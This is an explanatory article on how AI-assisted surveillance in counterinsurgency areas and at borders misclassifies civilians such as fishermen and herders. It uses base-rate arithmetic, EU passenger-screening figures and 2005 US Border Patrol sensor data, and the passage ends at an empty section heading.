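# AI surveillance in counterinsurgency areas and the misclassification of civilians

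## How security forces watch places where fighters and working civilians mix

Counterinsurgency is a state's operations against armed groups that live and move among civilians. Armies and police forces now use drones, ground sensors, phone records, face recognition and forecasting software to pick out the fighters, but many of the people they monitor are farming, herding, fishing or trading. In the Lake Chad basin, an area of waterways and swamp shared by Nigeria, Chad, Niger and Cameroon, fishermen work from the same islands as the jihadist group Boko Haram. A fisherman from the Nigerian town of Baga said in Citizen Digital's *Dozens of Nigerian fishermen feared dead after Chad army strikes jihadists* that fishermen pay Boko Haram a tax for access, and that the group's boats carry them out and bring them back with their catch.

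In May 2026 Boko Haram attacked Chadian army bases near Lake Chad, and Chad's air force struck back. When aircraft began to circle over the islands, fighters and fishermen fled at the same time. Abubakar Gamandi Usman, who chairs the Lake Chad Basin Fisheries Association of Nigeria, estimated in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline that more than 40 fishermen had died. He believed that the strikes hit some of them and that others drowned in overloaded boats. At the time of the report, nobody had recovered a body and neither government had commented on the claim. It is unclear from the reporting whether AI played a part.

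Livelihood use means all ordinary work and travel in the watched area, including fishing on those islands, farming, herding, mining, trade and gathering wood. Civilian misclassification means treating a civilian as a fighter or suspect, whether a machine, a person or both made the error. HumAngle's *Farmers and Fishers in Nigeria's North Caught between State and Non-state Attacks* quotes a fisher who said, "The military often mistakes us for terrorists," and added that the militants accuse the fishers of giving away their positions. A pilot who bombs an island knowing that fishermen are there has not misclassified them, and the accounts from Lake Chad do not settle whether the fishermen there were misclassified or knowingly bombed.

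Misclassification also harms civilians without killing them. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, security forces closed forests and high meadows to the Gujjar and Bakerwal herders who cross them every summer. Kashmir Times' *Nomads Enroute Their Summer Alpine Abodes are Stuck Midway* reported that families with valid permits had waited beside the road for weeks with hungry animals. One shepherd said soldiers stopped and questioned his group at every bend.

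### From the sensor to the investigation

Between a herder walking through a forest and a soldier stopping him there are several separate decisions. They form a chain of seven links.

1. A sensor takes in movement, heat, sound, radio traffic or a face, and gives out a signal such as a video feed, a vibration reading or a call record.
2. Detection takes that signal and yields a decision that a person, vehicle or object is present.
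3. Status inference takes the detected person, along with anything else the force holds on him, and yields a judgement that he is or is not a fighter or suspect.
4. An alert turns a detection or a status inference into a message that tells someone to look, stop, search or strike.
5. In human review, an analyst or officer receives the alert and the evidence behind it, and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more.
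6. Force begins with an accepted alert and an authorisation, and ends in a search, an arrest or a strike.
7. Investigation takes in reports of harm and the records of the operation, and produces a finding, sometimes a condolence letter, often a denial.

Real operations often skip links in this chain. Many fence alarms, for example, go straight from detection to alert and leave the responding patrol to judge a person's status. The chain still helps in locating an error, because each link inherits the mistakes of the one before it. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates this with a fictional story set in a war between two states. A phone enters a building under watch. Software translates a text message from it, matches the phone to a man named Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his calls,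 social media contacts and movements past cameras. Seven is the threshold for classing him as a member of the enemy force. The analyst has three minutes, looks at part of the evidence and confirms the score, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Because the story is fiction, it doesn't measure how often such errors happen, but it shows how a doubtful translation at the start of the chain can look like established fact to the officer at the end.

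### Detection and status inference

If a drone camera picks up a man with a long object at the edge of a wood, a detector can find both, and in good light it may tell a rifle from a staff. It cannot tell whether he belongs to an armed group. Even a confirmed rifle doesn't settle this, since hunters and village guards carry guns too. That information has to come from an informant, a list of names, or pattern-of-life analysis, which infers who someone is from repeated movements, contacts and habits. Pattern-of-life analysis is hard to apply on Lake Chad, where the fishermen travel in Boko Haram's boats, pay its taxes and sleep on its islands, so their contacts and routes would look much like a recruit's.

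An American raid in Syria in 2019 shows the difference between detecting a vehicle and identifying the people in it. Special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from a day's work at an olive press. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying computer vision to drone and other imagery, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that helicopters killed two of the men and that the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but someone then had to decide that the people inside were enemies, and by Barakat's account that decision was wrong. The US military rejected his claim of harm and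 never released the results of a second review. Better detection does not prevent this kind of error and may add to it, because commanders must then guess who is in a larger number of vehicles.

### Four families of system

Border sensors include buried vibration sensors, radar, fence alarms and cameras on towers. They mostly detect that someone is there. Whether that person is a fighter or a civilian is inferred from the location, on the reasoning that an honest person has no business near the line at night. This reasoning fails wherever people graze animals or farm up to the fence. *Anti-Infiltration Grid improved, enhanced, upgraded to thwart intrusion bids on LoC* (Pargal, 2026) reports that India's army uses drones and surveillance cameras in the districts of Poonch, Rajouri, Baramulla and Kupwara, along the Line of Control, which divides Indian-administered from Pakistani-administered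 Kashmir. In June 2026 India's home minister, Amit Shah, also spoke of a "smart border" with drones, sensors and smart fencing, but the plan was still in its final design stage, according to The New Indian Express' *India to launch smart border pilot project to enhance security, surveillance* (2026). The pilot would cover seven or eight places and start in 2027, according to Prokerala's *Smart Border Project to create impregnable security grid* (2026).

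Drone video analysis ranges from an officer watching a live feed to software that marks people and vehicles on the screen. In the forests of Jammu, quadcopters fly ahead of the foot columns and troops move according to what the feed shows. Officers told Deccan Herald that thermal imagers now let them find heat signatures through gaps in foliage in complete darkness. They described people reading the images and mentioned no automated recognition. Body heat alone does not distinguish a herder from a militant. Dense canopy interferes with the drones' signals and bad weather spoils the pictures, which may be part of why the searches run so long. Newswav's *Anti-terror ops in Jammu's forest becoming longer, more complex* described an operation in a Rajouri forest, under way since 23 May 2026, to find two or three men. In Niger, a military drone strike hit a village market at Kokoloko in January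 2026 and killed 17 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The organisation could not identify the drone model, though Niger has reportedly bought Turkish drones that can carry sensors with live video.

Person scoring and face matching both start from an individual. A scoring system combines data such as calls, contacts and travel into a suspicion score. A face matcher compares a camera image with a stored photograph. ANI's *Project Hawk Eye* (2026) reported that Kashmir's police have put 416 face-matching cameras along a single pilgrimage route. Myanmar's military, which has fought armed resistance across much of the country since its 2021 coup, runs a nationwide Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System (PSMS) on computers at checkpoints and hotels. *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026), an analysis by the conflict-data organisation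 ACLED, describes PSMS as working alongside AI-enabled cameras and databases of identity records and biometric data. A correct match shows only that a person is on a watchlist, not that he belongs there. According to Human Rights Myanmar, the military keeps adding former political prisoners to its list after releasing them under amnesties.

Place-based forecasts use records of past events and other data to map where trouble is likely, without identifying individuals. Colombia's police adopted a service model in 2024 that uses real-time data to identify crime hotspots, and the country's Aerospace Force reports building risk models for conflict zones, according to Global Voices' *The technological transformation of Colombia's armed conflict* (2026). People still decide where to go, but they base their decisions on maps drawn by software. Someone who farms inside a hotspot will meet more patrols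 than someone who farms outside it, and so is more likely to be misclassified. Global Voices also warns that uneven regional data can concentrate surveillance on already stigmatized areas.

### Three error rates in words

Any of these systems can make two kinds of error, which three rates measure. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people or events that the system flags. The miss rate is the share of real targets it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Eight invented cases from a watched forest show how each outcome counts toward these rates.

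| What happens in the forest | Alert? | Outcome | Effect on the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A herder leads goats to water | Yes | False alert | Raises false positive rate, lowers precision |
| A woman gathers firewood | No | Correct silence | Lowers false positive rate |
| A farmer walks home after dark with a spade | Yes | False alert | Raises false positive rate, lowers precision |
| A trader leads a mule along a hill path | No | Correct silence | Lowers false positive rate |
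| A fighter crosses a clearing with a rifle | Yes | Correct alert | Lowers miss rate, raises precision |
| A fighter lies under dense canopy | No | Miss | Raises miss rate |
| A fighter buys food in a village, unarmed | No | Miss | Raises miss rate |
| A fighter telephones from a hideout | Yes | Correct alert | Lowers miss rate, raises precision |

The three rates have different denominators, and each requires different data. Precision is a share of alerts, so a force can calculate it by honestly following up every alert. The false positive rate is a share of all the harmless people who passed the sensor, so someone has to count them, including the thousands who set nothing off. The miss rate is a share of all the fighters who were there, including those nobody found. If the base rate (the share of watched people who are fighters) is low enough, a system can flag only a tiny share of harmless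 people and still send out mostly false alerts, as Bayes' rule shows.

The rates also depend on what the detector was tested to identify. A detector may find nearly every person in a video but have no known error rates for identifying fighters. A claim about accuracy means little unless it is clear whether its maker tested the detector on finding people or on identifying fighters.

Myanmar's military claimed that its PSMS system flagged 1,657 "fugitives" between 7 March and 21 May 2025, and that police then arrested them. None of the three rates can be calculated from that figure, because it leaves out how many people the system checked, how many it flagged wrongly and how many wanted people it missed.

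### What is known of the machine's part

Many recorded misclassifications of civilians did not involve AI, or people outside the security force cannot tell whether they did. Three labels distinguish these incidents.

The label "AI role documented" applies when a named source ties a machine's output to the particular operation. The 2019 Barisha strike has qualified only since 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson disclosed the AI detection in a book about Project Maven.

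The label "AI role unknown" applies when the force used AI tools in the area or period, or could have, and no one has established whether they contributed. In May 2023 an American strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hasan Masto, a civilian. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, later admitted that its forces had mistaken him for the Al Qaeda member they were targeting. It kept many of the findings classified and published nothing about the tools involved. The label also applies to the Myanmar arrests. Human Rights Myanmar describes PSMS as a system with AI and facial recognition, but Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* cites sources who said that officials were in practice checking personal details by hand against a digitised national database.

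The label "AI role absent" requires positive evidence, such as an account of the decision that rules out the use of AI, or a date before such tools existed. The lack of any mention of AI is not enough. The order that closed the Kashmir meadows nearly meets this standard, because it excluded herders as a group and didn't require an AI output about any one of them.

Many cases are unknown because forces seldom disclose which operations used AI. According to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the Barisha investigation that Airwars published, the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. The information that forces do release tends to be favorable to them. In February 2024 the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and that same month CENTCOM's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that machine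 learning had helped to identify them. The military did not acknowledge until late that year that it had probably killed civilians. One of the dead was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car when a missile struck it, so he may have been a bystander whom nobody mistook for a fighter.

When reporters asked in 2026 whether AI had contributed to that strike, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the answer implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. The records may also exist but have been unavailable to the spokesperson.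 However, Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets, so an ordinary inquiry would be unlikely to find an AI error.

False alerts that lead to nothing worse than a search leave even less evidence. When an officer dismisses the alert, or a patrol questions a herder and lets him go, there is no body or claim to investigate. For similar reasons, claims that these systems are effective go largely unchecked. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, concludes that many claims made for military AI remain untested.

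The law does little to make states disclose how often these systems misclassify civilians. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that states use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, as Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable* points out. The same article cites a study of data protection in fourteen African countries, which found that national security exceptions narrow the law in seven of them. In those seven, a fisherman or herder whom a system has wrongly flagged may have no legal way to find out.

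## Why most alerts can be wrong: the effect of base rates

Even if a security force published its false positive rate and its miss rate, readers could not work out its precision, because precision also depends on the base rate. Counting the people in a hypothetical district shows how much the base rate matters.

### Counting people

In a hypothetical district with 100,000 adults, 200 are fighters. Software scans everyone's phone records for signs of insurgent activity. It flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians.

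The software finds 180 of the 200 fighters (90%) and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,800 civilian adults, or 998 people. That makes 1,178 alerts, of which 180 are correct. The precision is therefore 180 ÷ 1,178, or about 15%, and the other 85% of alerts point to civilians.

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, turns this count into a formula:

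precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The detection rate is the share of fighters that the software flags, or one minus the miss rate. The numerator is the share of the whole population who are flagged fighters, and the denominator is the share who are flagged, whether fighters or civilians. In the invented district, flagged fighters make up 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018 of the population, and flagged civilians make up 0.998 × 0.01 = 0.00998. The share of flagged people who are fighters is therefore 0.0018 / 0.01178 = 0.153. Multiplying the two population shares by 100,000 gives the 180 fighters and 998 civilians.

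Even if the software found all 200 fighters, precision would rise only to about 17%. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. To reach 90% precision with 180 correct alerts, the software could produce only 20 false ones. That means wrongly flagging about 0.02% of the 99,800 civilians, or one in 5,000 instead of one in 100.

A vendor could still truthfully call this software 99% accurate, because it classifies 98,982 of the 100,000 adults correctly. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99.8% accurate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects to accuracy as a measure because accuracy gives a harmless event the software ignores the same weight as an attack it catches, and harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

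People studying machine learning also overlook the base rate. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, asked people taking introductory machine learning courses about software that finds every photo of a lion but also flags 5% of other photos. One photo in 1,000 shows a lion. If the software flags a photo, the chance that it shows a lion is about 2%. Of the first 98 people they asked, 39% chose that answer and 32% chose 95%.

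A later group of 153 students answered the lion question and a matching one about diseased tomato plants that used counts, such as "5 out of 100", instead of percentages. Half got the percentage version right and 58% got the version with counts right, so counts make the problem easier, but about four in ten students still got it wrong. An officer who has to act on an alert within minutes is unlikely to do better unless the alert comes with its precision.

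### Daily scans and thresholds

The best-known statement of the problem for automated alarms is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), a computer security paper about software that searches a network's activity logs for break-ins. In its hypothetical network, a few dozen users generate a million log records a day. Two attempted break-ins leave about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records are signs of an intrusion.

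Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, Axelsson calculated, a guard would face some 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and would come to ignore them all. Axelsson acknowledges that the base rate was an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. As long as harmless events vastly outnumber break-ins, the false alarm rate limits how useful the detector can be.

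More than twenty years later, Erbacher, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, found little improvement. Most detectors of this kind still flagged around one harmless event in 100, and the best about one in 1,000. Erbacher calculated that, at a false positive rate of 0.37%, a detector on a network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

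False alerts also add up when surveillance is repeated. Suppose engineers improve the phone software until it wrongly flags only 0.1% of civilians, and the army runs it every day. It would produce about 100 false alerts a day, or more than 36,000 a year. If chance alone decided whom it flagged each day, about 30,500 different civilians, three in ten of the adult population, would be wrongly flagged at least once during the year. If the same habits triggered it each time, roughly the same 100 people would be flagged every day.

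The software also cannot find all 200 fighters on a given day, because most of them are asleep, at home or away. If ten do something detectable, it flags nine, along with the 100 civilians. Precision falls to about 8%, even though the false positive rate is ten times lower than before.

Someone also has to choose how suspicious a person must look before the software sends an alert. In the fictional kill chain that the AI Now Institute and Airwars published, the threshold was seven out of ten. Lowering a threshold catches more fighters and more civilians, and raising it does the reverse. Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve always runs from a system that flags nobody to one that flags everybody. In the invented district, a single scan at three thresholds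 might give these results:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Medium | 180 | 20 | 998 | 15% |
| Low | 196 | 4 | 4,990 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 80 more fighters and adds 948 false alerts, about 12 for each fighter. Lowering it from medium to low finds only 16 more fighters and adds about 250 false alerts for each. The right threshold depends on what follows an alert, which the curve does not show. A low threshold may be tolerable if an alert only leads an analyst to look at the video again. Even the high threshold is a poor basis for a strike, since a third of the people it flags are civilians.

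### Why a second check may not help

Forces seldom act on one system alone. Suppose the army sends drones to look at the 1,178 people the phone software flagged, and the drone software also flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians. It flags 162 of the 180 fighters. If its errors are independent of the phone software's, it flags 1% of the 998 civilians, or about 10. Fighters make up 94% of the 172 people still under suspicion, but the army now misses 38 fighters instead of 20.

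Now suppose that the drone software repeats half of the phone software's false alarms. It still flags 162 fighters, but it also flags 499 civilians, so precision is only about 25%. Judged alone, the drone software is as accurate as before. If it scanned the whole district, it would still flag 998 civilians, or 1%, but 499 of them would be people the phone software had also flagged. Separate tests of the two systems would therefore give the same results in both scenarios. The army can find the overlap only by testing both systems on the same civilians.

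False alarms repeat because the same harmless fact can set off both the phone software and the drone software. When a farmer waters his fields at night, his phone moves while most phones are still, and the drone's thermal camera shows a lone warm figure far from any road. Both systems can flag him simply because he is out at night. An analyst watching the drone video may also assume that honest people are indoors by then, and so make the same error. Similarly, the suspicious contacts, routes and tax payments of Lake Chad fishermen all result from fishing in waters that Boko Haram controls, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

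The invented district has one fighter for every 499 civilians, so the odds that a given person is a fighter are 1 to 499. An alert from the phone software multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate (0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90). The odds become 90 to 499, which is the same 15% probability as before. An independent alert from the drone multiplies the odds by 90 again. But if the drone software repeats half of the phone software's false alarms, its alert multiplies them by only 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5). A commander who treats that alert as independent overstates its weight by a factor of 50.

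To reach 90% precision, the drone software could repeat no more than 18 of the 998 false alarms. Another system that detects unusual behaviour is unlikely to do this. Asking a neighbour who knows whose field it is, or visiting in daylight, is more likely to work because neither depends on whether the farmer's behaviour looks unusual from a distance.

### Air passenger screening

In the following decades, critics made the base-rate argument against counter-terrorism data mining, which searches the records of whole populations for signs of terrorism. They applied it to SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that scored phone users in Pakistan, and to the screening of air passengers. Timme Bisgaard Munk stated the conclusion in the title of a 2017 article, "100,000 false positives for every real terrorist".

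In the European Union, airlines must send passenger name records (PNR), the details travellers give when booking, to a police unit in each country. Software compares the records with police databases and with patterns that authorities associate with crime, such as last-minute bookings, cash payments or needlessly expensive routes. Staff must review every match before passing it to the border police or customs.

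*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites a calculation from the digital rights network EDRi and the legal scholar Douwe Korff that travel screening would produce 500,000 false positives a year across the EU if it were 99.9% accurate. The 99.9% is an assumption. The paper gives no counts of real hits or confirmations, and it notes that EU member states have no duty to report false positive or miss rates.

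The European Commission (2020) reported that in 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and that staff passed on 0.11%, or fewer than one in five of those flagged. In 2018 the shares were 0.25% and 0.04%. The Commission took this as proof that the system was well targeted, since it left the vast majority of travellers alone. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* cites much the same result as evidence that the system is unfit for its purpose, because by the Commission's own figures the software was wrong about five of every six people it flagged. The two claims are compatible because the Commission divided by all passengers and EDRi by those flagged.

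The German government publishes fuller figures in its answers to parliament. The 2024 column below comes from the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and the 2025 column from its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The passenger figures include frequent flyers more than once.

| Germany | 2024 | 2025 |
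|---|---|---|
| Passengers in the data | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from travel patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases that staff confirmed and passed on | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Wanted people found, with action taken | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests among them | 1,525 | 1,556 |

Staff confirmed 42% of cases in 2024 and 41% in 2025. The 146,636 cases they did not confirm in 2025 amount to 0.08% of passengers, close to the 0.1% the critics had assumed. Since February 2023, a European court ruling has required German reviewers to apply stricter legal tests before passing a case on, so some of these may have been true matches.

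Confirmation means only that a passenger's data matched an entry in a police database or a travel pattern, not that the passenger is a terrorist. In 2025, 76,204 referrals concerned wanted objects, which include missing travel documents, and the government has not evaluated the outcomes of these referrals. The government made one arrest for every 159 cases, and the published figures do not separate terrorism from other crimes.

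The confirmation rate also depends on how hits are counted. For 2023, the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* listed 383,778 hits and 68,856 confirmed cases, an apparent confirmation rate of 18%. But one passenger can set off several hits, and from 2024 the government combined these into a single case. This change may explain much of the apparent rise from 18% to 42%, and the software may not have improved at all.

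A confirmation rate near 40% is far better than the 15% in the invented district because of the kind of error the reviewers correct. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who shares a name with someone on a list. A date of birth or passport number can clear this up, and neither depends on the name, so the review is close to an independent second check. A match to a travel pattern is harder to resolve. A traveller who paid cash for a roundabout route may be a smuggler or may have found an odd ticket, and checking a register will not settle it. Pattern matches resemble the phone and drone software much more closely than database matches do, but the German figures do not include a separate confirmation rate for pattern matches. The reviewers' own error rate is also unknown.

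In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice nevertheless upheld the screening, relying on human review and limiting the system to what is strictly necessary. Wernick and colleagues argue that the Court never dealt with the base rate, and that it assumed reviewers would catch errors without considering how many there would be.

The public may not press lawmakers to deal with it either. The same researchers surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults, giving them an example in which the software wrongly flagged some of 200 passengers. They estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 ferry passengers. The answers did not detectably change with the number of real criminals the software caught in the example, which ranged from none to four. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in the police helps to explain this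 tolerance, and that people may think of false alarms as something that happens to others. Neither explanation would apply easily to herders whom soldiers stop repeatedly.

### Watching places where fighters are more common

A commander could object that no army searches 100,000 people at random. It watches a valley where fighters have been active, and it combines phone records with informants and captured documents. By Bayes' rule, narrowing the search this way makes each alert more likely to be correct. Suppose that 100 of the 200 fighters live in a valley with 2,000 adults, so the base rate there is 5% instead of 0.2%. The original phone software, run only on the valley, flags 90 fighters and 19 civilians. The higher base rate alone raises its precision to 83%, but this search misses the 100 fighters who live elsewhere.

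The defence holds if two conditions are met. Evidence other than the behaviour that sets off the software, such as a prisoner's account that soldiers have checked or the remains of a camp, must show that fighters are concentrated in the valley. The software's false positive rate must also stay at 1% there. It may rise, because fighters often choose places where many people move at night, use back paths or avoid the authorities, so civilians there can look suspicious more often. If the software flagged 10% of the valley's civilians, it would send 190 false alerts with its 90 correct ones, and precision would drop to 32%.

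The first condition fails when the base rate is estimated from earlier suspicion. An army that assumed that all 1,178 alerts in the invented district were correct would put the base rate at 1.2%, six times the true figure. Arrest records and watchlists can mislead in the same way. Myanmar's watchlist includes released political prisoners, so a township may have many names on it only because the military has arrested many people there. Suppose the valley has 10 fighters but headquarters believes it has 100. The software flags 9 fighters and 20 civilians, a precision of 31%, while headquarters still expects 83%.

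Targeting can also widen until it excludes almost nothing. The Court of Justice allowed passenger screening on flights within the EU only where there is a terrorist threat, or on particular routes, airports or travel patterns that give grounds for it. Germany selects its routes by a risk assessment, but by the end of 2025 it was processing data from every incoming route within the EU and 235 outgoing ones. It screened about 632,000 flights within the EU that year, up from about 540,000 in 2024. The German government did not publish any measure of whether the added routes carried more wanted people than the ones it left out.

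An army that knows its software's error rates could check its estimate of the number of fighters in the valley by counting alerts. It should expect about 109 alerts if there are 100 fighters, but only about 29 if there are 10. The check works only if someone has measured the false positive rate on civilians who live in that valley. If the software wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 1%, 10 fighters would produce 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, again about 109 in total. The count would seem to confirm headquarters' estimate of 100 fighters, but only about 8% of the alerts would be correct.

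## Ground sensors, camera towers and smart fences at borders

Someone has to check in person what set off each alert to learn how often a sensor wrongly flags local residents. The US Border Patrol, which polices the land borders between official crossings, was sending agents to do this by 2005. Its records from that year are patchy, but they are still the best public count of what buried sensors pick up.

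### What sets off a sensor

Agents bury seismic sensors beside trails to detect vibration. When the vibration exceeds a set strength, the sensor radios a signal to a control room and resets. *Allegations Regarding Sensors*, a Justice Department Office of Inspector General inquiry into complaints by agents around San Diego in the 1990s, explains how little information that signal contains. One person jumping up and down can register many "hits", while a group walking past may register fewer hits than it has members, because some pass while the sensor resets. Animals, vehicles and thunder also set it off. One person interviewed for the inquiry compared the sensor to a doorbell, because someone has to go and look to find out who set it off.

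Other sensors provide a little more information. A magnetic sensor reacts to iron and steel moving nearby, so it detects a pickup truck but not a cow, regardless of who is driving. Radar uses the echoes of radio waves to measure a moving object's position and speed. A thermal camera produces an image of body heat that usually lets a person tell a man from a cow. None of these sensors shows why the man is there, since a smuggler and a rancher's son can walk at the same pace, weigh about the same and give off the same heat.

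Border agents can reduce false alerts by lowering a sensor's sensitivity, or by burying several sensors in a line and estimating direction, speed and numbers from the order in which they are triggered. They can also mute sensors. Stations near San Diego did this when livestock was nearby, and used timers to silence sensors at construction sites during the working day. A timer works only if harmless people keep to a timetable, and it also hides anyone else who passes during those hours.

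Supervisors also sometimes muted sensors because they had nobody to send. One witness recalled a supervisor saying it was too demoralising for agents to hear hits they could not respond to. Axelsson predicted a similar reaction from a guard who faces a hundred false alarms a day.

### Five days of alerts in 2005

In December 2005, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which had taken over the Border Patrol, published *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders*. The report counts alerts and their causes, covering every entry in the Border Patrol's alert log for five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005, in three sectors on the Mexican border and three on the Canadian border.

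These borders were not counterinsurgency zones, and the agents were mostly looking for migrants and smugglers. The sensors had no AI, so any mistakes they led to belong under "AI role absent". The figures show the results a simple detector produces where people live and work. The table gives the results for the three south-western sectors.

| Source of the alert | Alerts | Led to an arrest | Crossers detected but not caught | False alarm | Cause never established |
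|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried sensors | 29,710 | 252 (under 1%) | 3% | 34% | 62% |
| Camera operators | 155 | 89 (57%) | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reports by people | 780 | 382 (49%) | 4% | 40% | 7% |

Agents established a cause for only 38% of the sensor alerts, or about 11,300. Of these, 90% came from local traffic, trains, animals and similar sources, and 2% from faults, repairs or weather. Another 2% led to arrests, and 6% came from crossers who turned back, got away or were waiting near the border. If both groups of crossers count as correct alerts, the sensors' precision was about 8% of the alerts with a known cause.

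That 8% applies to the whole sample only if the unexplained alerts resembled the explained ones. Precision was about 4% if every unexplained alert was false, and about 66% if crossers caused them all. The inspector general thought crossers caused only a small share of the unexplained alerts. That share may still be larger than among the explained alerts, because alerts went unexplained when no agent was free or the agent arrived too late, which happens most on nights when many people are crossing.

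The result from the Canadian border is clearer because agents there explained 93% of the 2,077 sensor alerts. Five alerts led to arrests. Fewer than 1% of the explained alerts came from crossers who turned back or got away, and nearly all the rest had harmless causes. This is due to the base rate, since the buried sensors were of the same kind but far fewer people crossed illegally.

The number of alerts also explains why so many went unanswered. In the south-west, each sector received an alert about every 44 seconds, or nearly 2,000 a day. In one control room, a single employee was handling the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras, using three keyboards to steer the cameras.

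The comparison that makes cameras and human reports look far better than sensors is partly unfair, as the inspector general warned. A sensor logs an alert every time it trips, but camera operators opened a record only after seeing something questionable on the screen, so they had already excluded harmless farmers from the count. The 1% false alarm rate for cameras therefore reflects the operators' judgment as well as the equipment. It also leaves out everything the operators missed, and the cameras of 2005 could not detect movement by themselves.

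Human reports came from citizens, agents and other officials, and 40% of them were false alarms even though a person had already judged the scene. The reports also included vehicle stops, of which one sector logged 244 and another logged none.

The report also warns that the six sectors did not share a single category for recording how agents responded. One sector labelled 10,252 sensor alerts "Unidentified" and three "Not Available", while another labelled 7,503 "Not Available" and none "Unidentified". The report also cautions that arrests are a poor measure of success, because they depend on how many agents are on duty and fall when a camera scares people away. The log did not record when a sensor and a camera had worked together. None of the sector officials the inspectors interviewed said they were analysing the accuracy of alerts.

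The data are not enough to calculate a false positive rate or a miss rate, because nobody counted the people who passed without tripping a sensor. Border Patrol officials said that they would need to know how many people had tried to cross and how many had succeeded, and that these numbers were hard to get.

These figures probably overstate how accurate the sensors would be for an army hunting insurgents, because the 8% counts every illegal crosser as a correct alert. If the sensors were meant to find fighters, alerts set off by migrants would also be false.

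### What AI towers add

Software on an AI tower filters sensor data before it reaches the patrol. Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023) describes towers on which radar scans in a full circle for miles and software separates people from desert animals. Border Patrol staff receive the images and decide whether to send agents. The agency can also block out parts of the view, such as houses on private ranches.

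Border surveillance systems rely on three functions. Object classification labels a shape in the picture as, for example, a person, animal or vehicle. Tracking follows that shape from one frame to the next, so that one person walking produces one alert instead of many. Fusion combines sensors, so that radar locates a moving object and the camera turns to show what it is. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) describes an official slide in which a buried sensor trips and alerts a tower, whose software identifies, classifies and tracks the object before a human takes over.

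Software that distinguishes people from animals should remove many of the false alerts of 2005, but the old data do not show how many, because the inspector general put local traffic, trains and animals into one category. Local people would still set off alerts, because the software is built to detect people.

Some makers say their software can identify what a person is carrying. In Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, Mike Wagner of General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), which has put up about 200 towers, says the software it uses has learned to recognise a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle, and a person with a backpack "full of potential contraband". Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego* also reports that the towers can tell a passerby from potential smuggling.

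The first two labels are detections, but the backpack label is an inference about a person's status, because the camera shows a bag and not its contents, and hikers carry bags too. A model trained on years of border footage may learn that large packs often go with smuggling on a certain trail. That pattern reflects the base rate on that trail and would mislead in a valley where people carry firewood or fodder on their backs.

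### What outsiders have found

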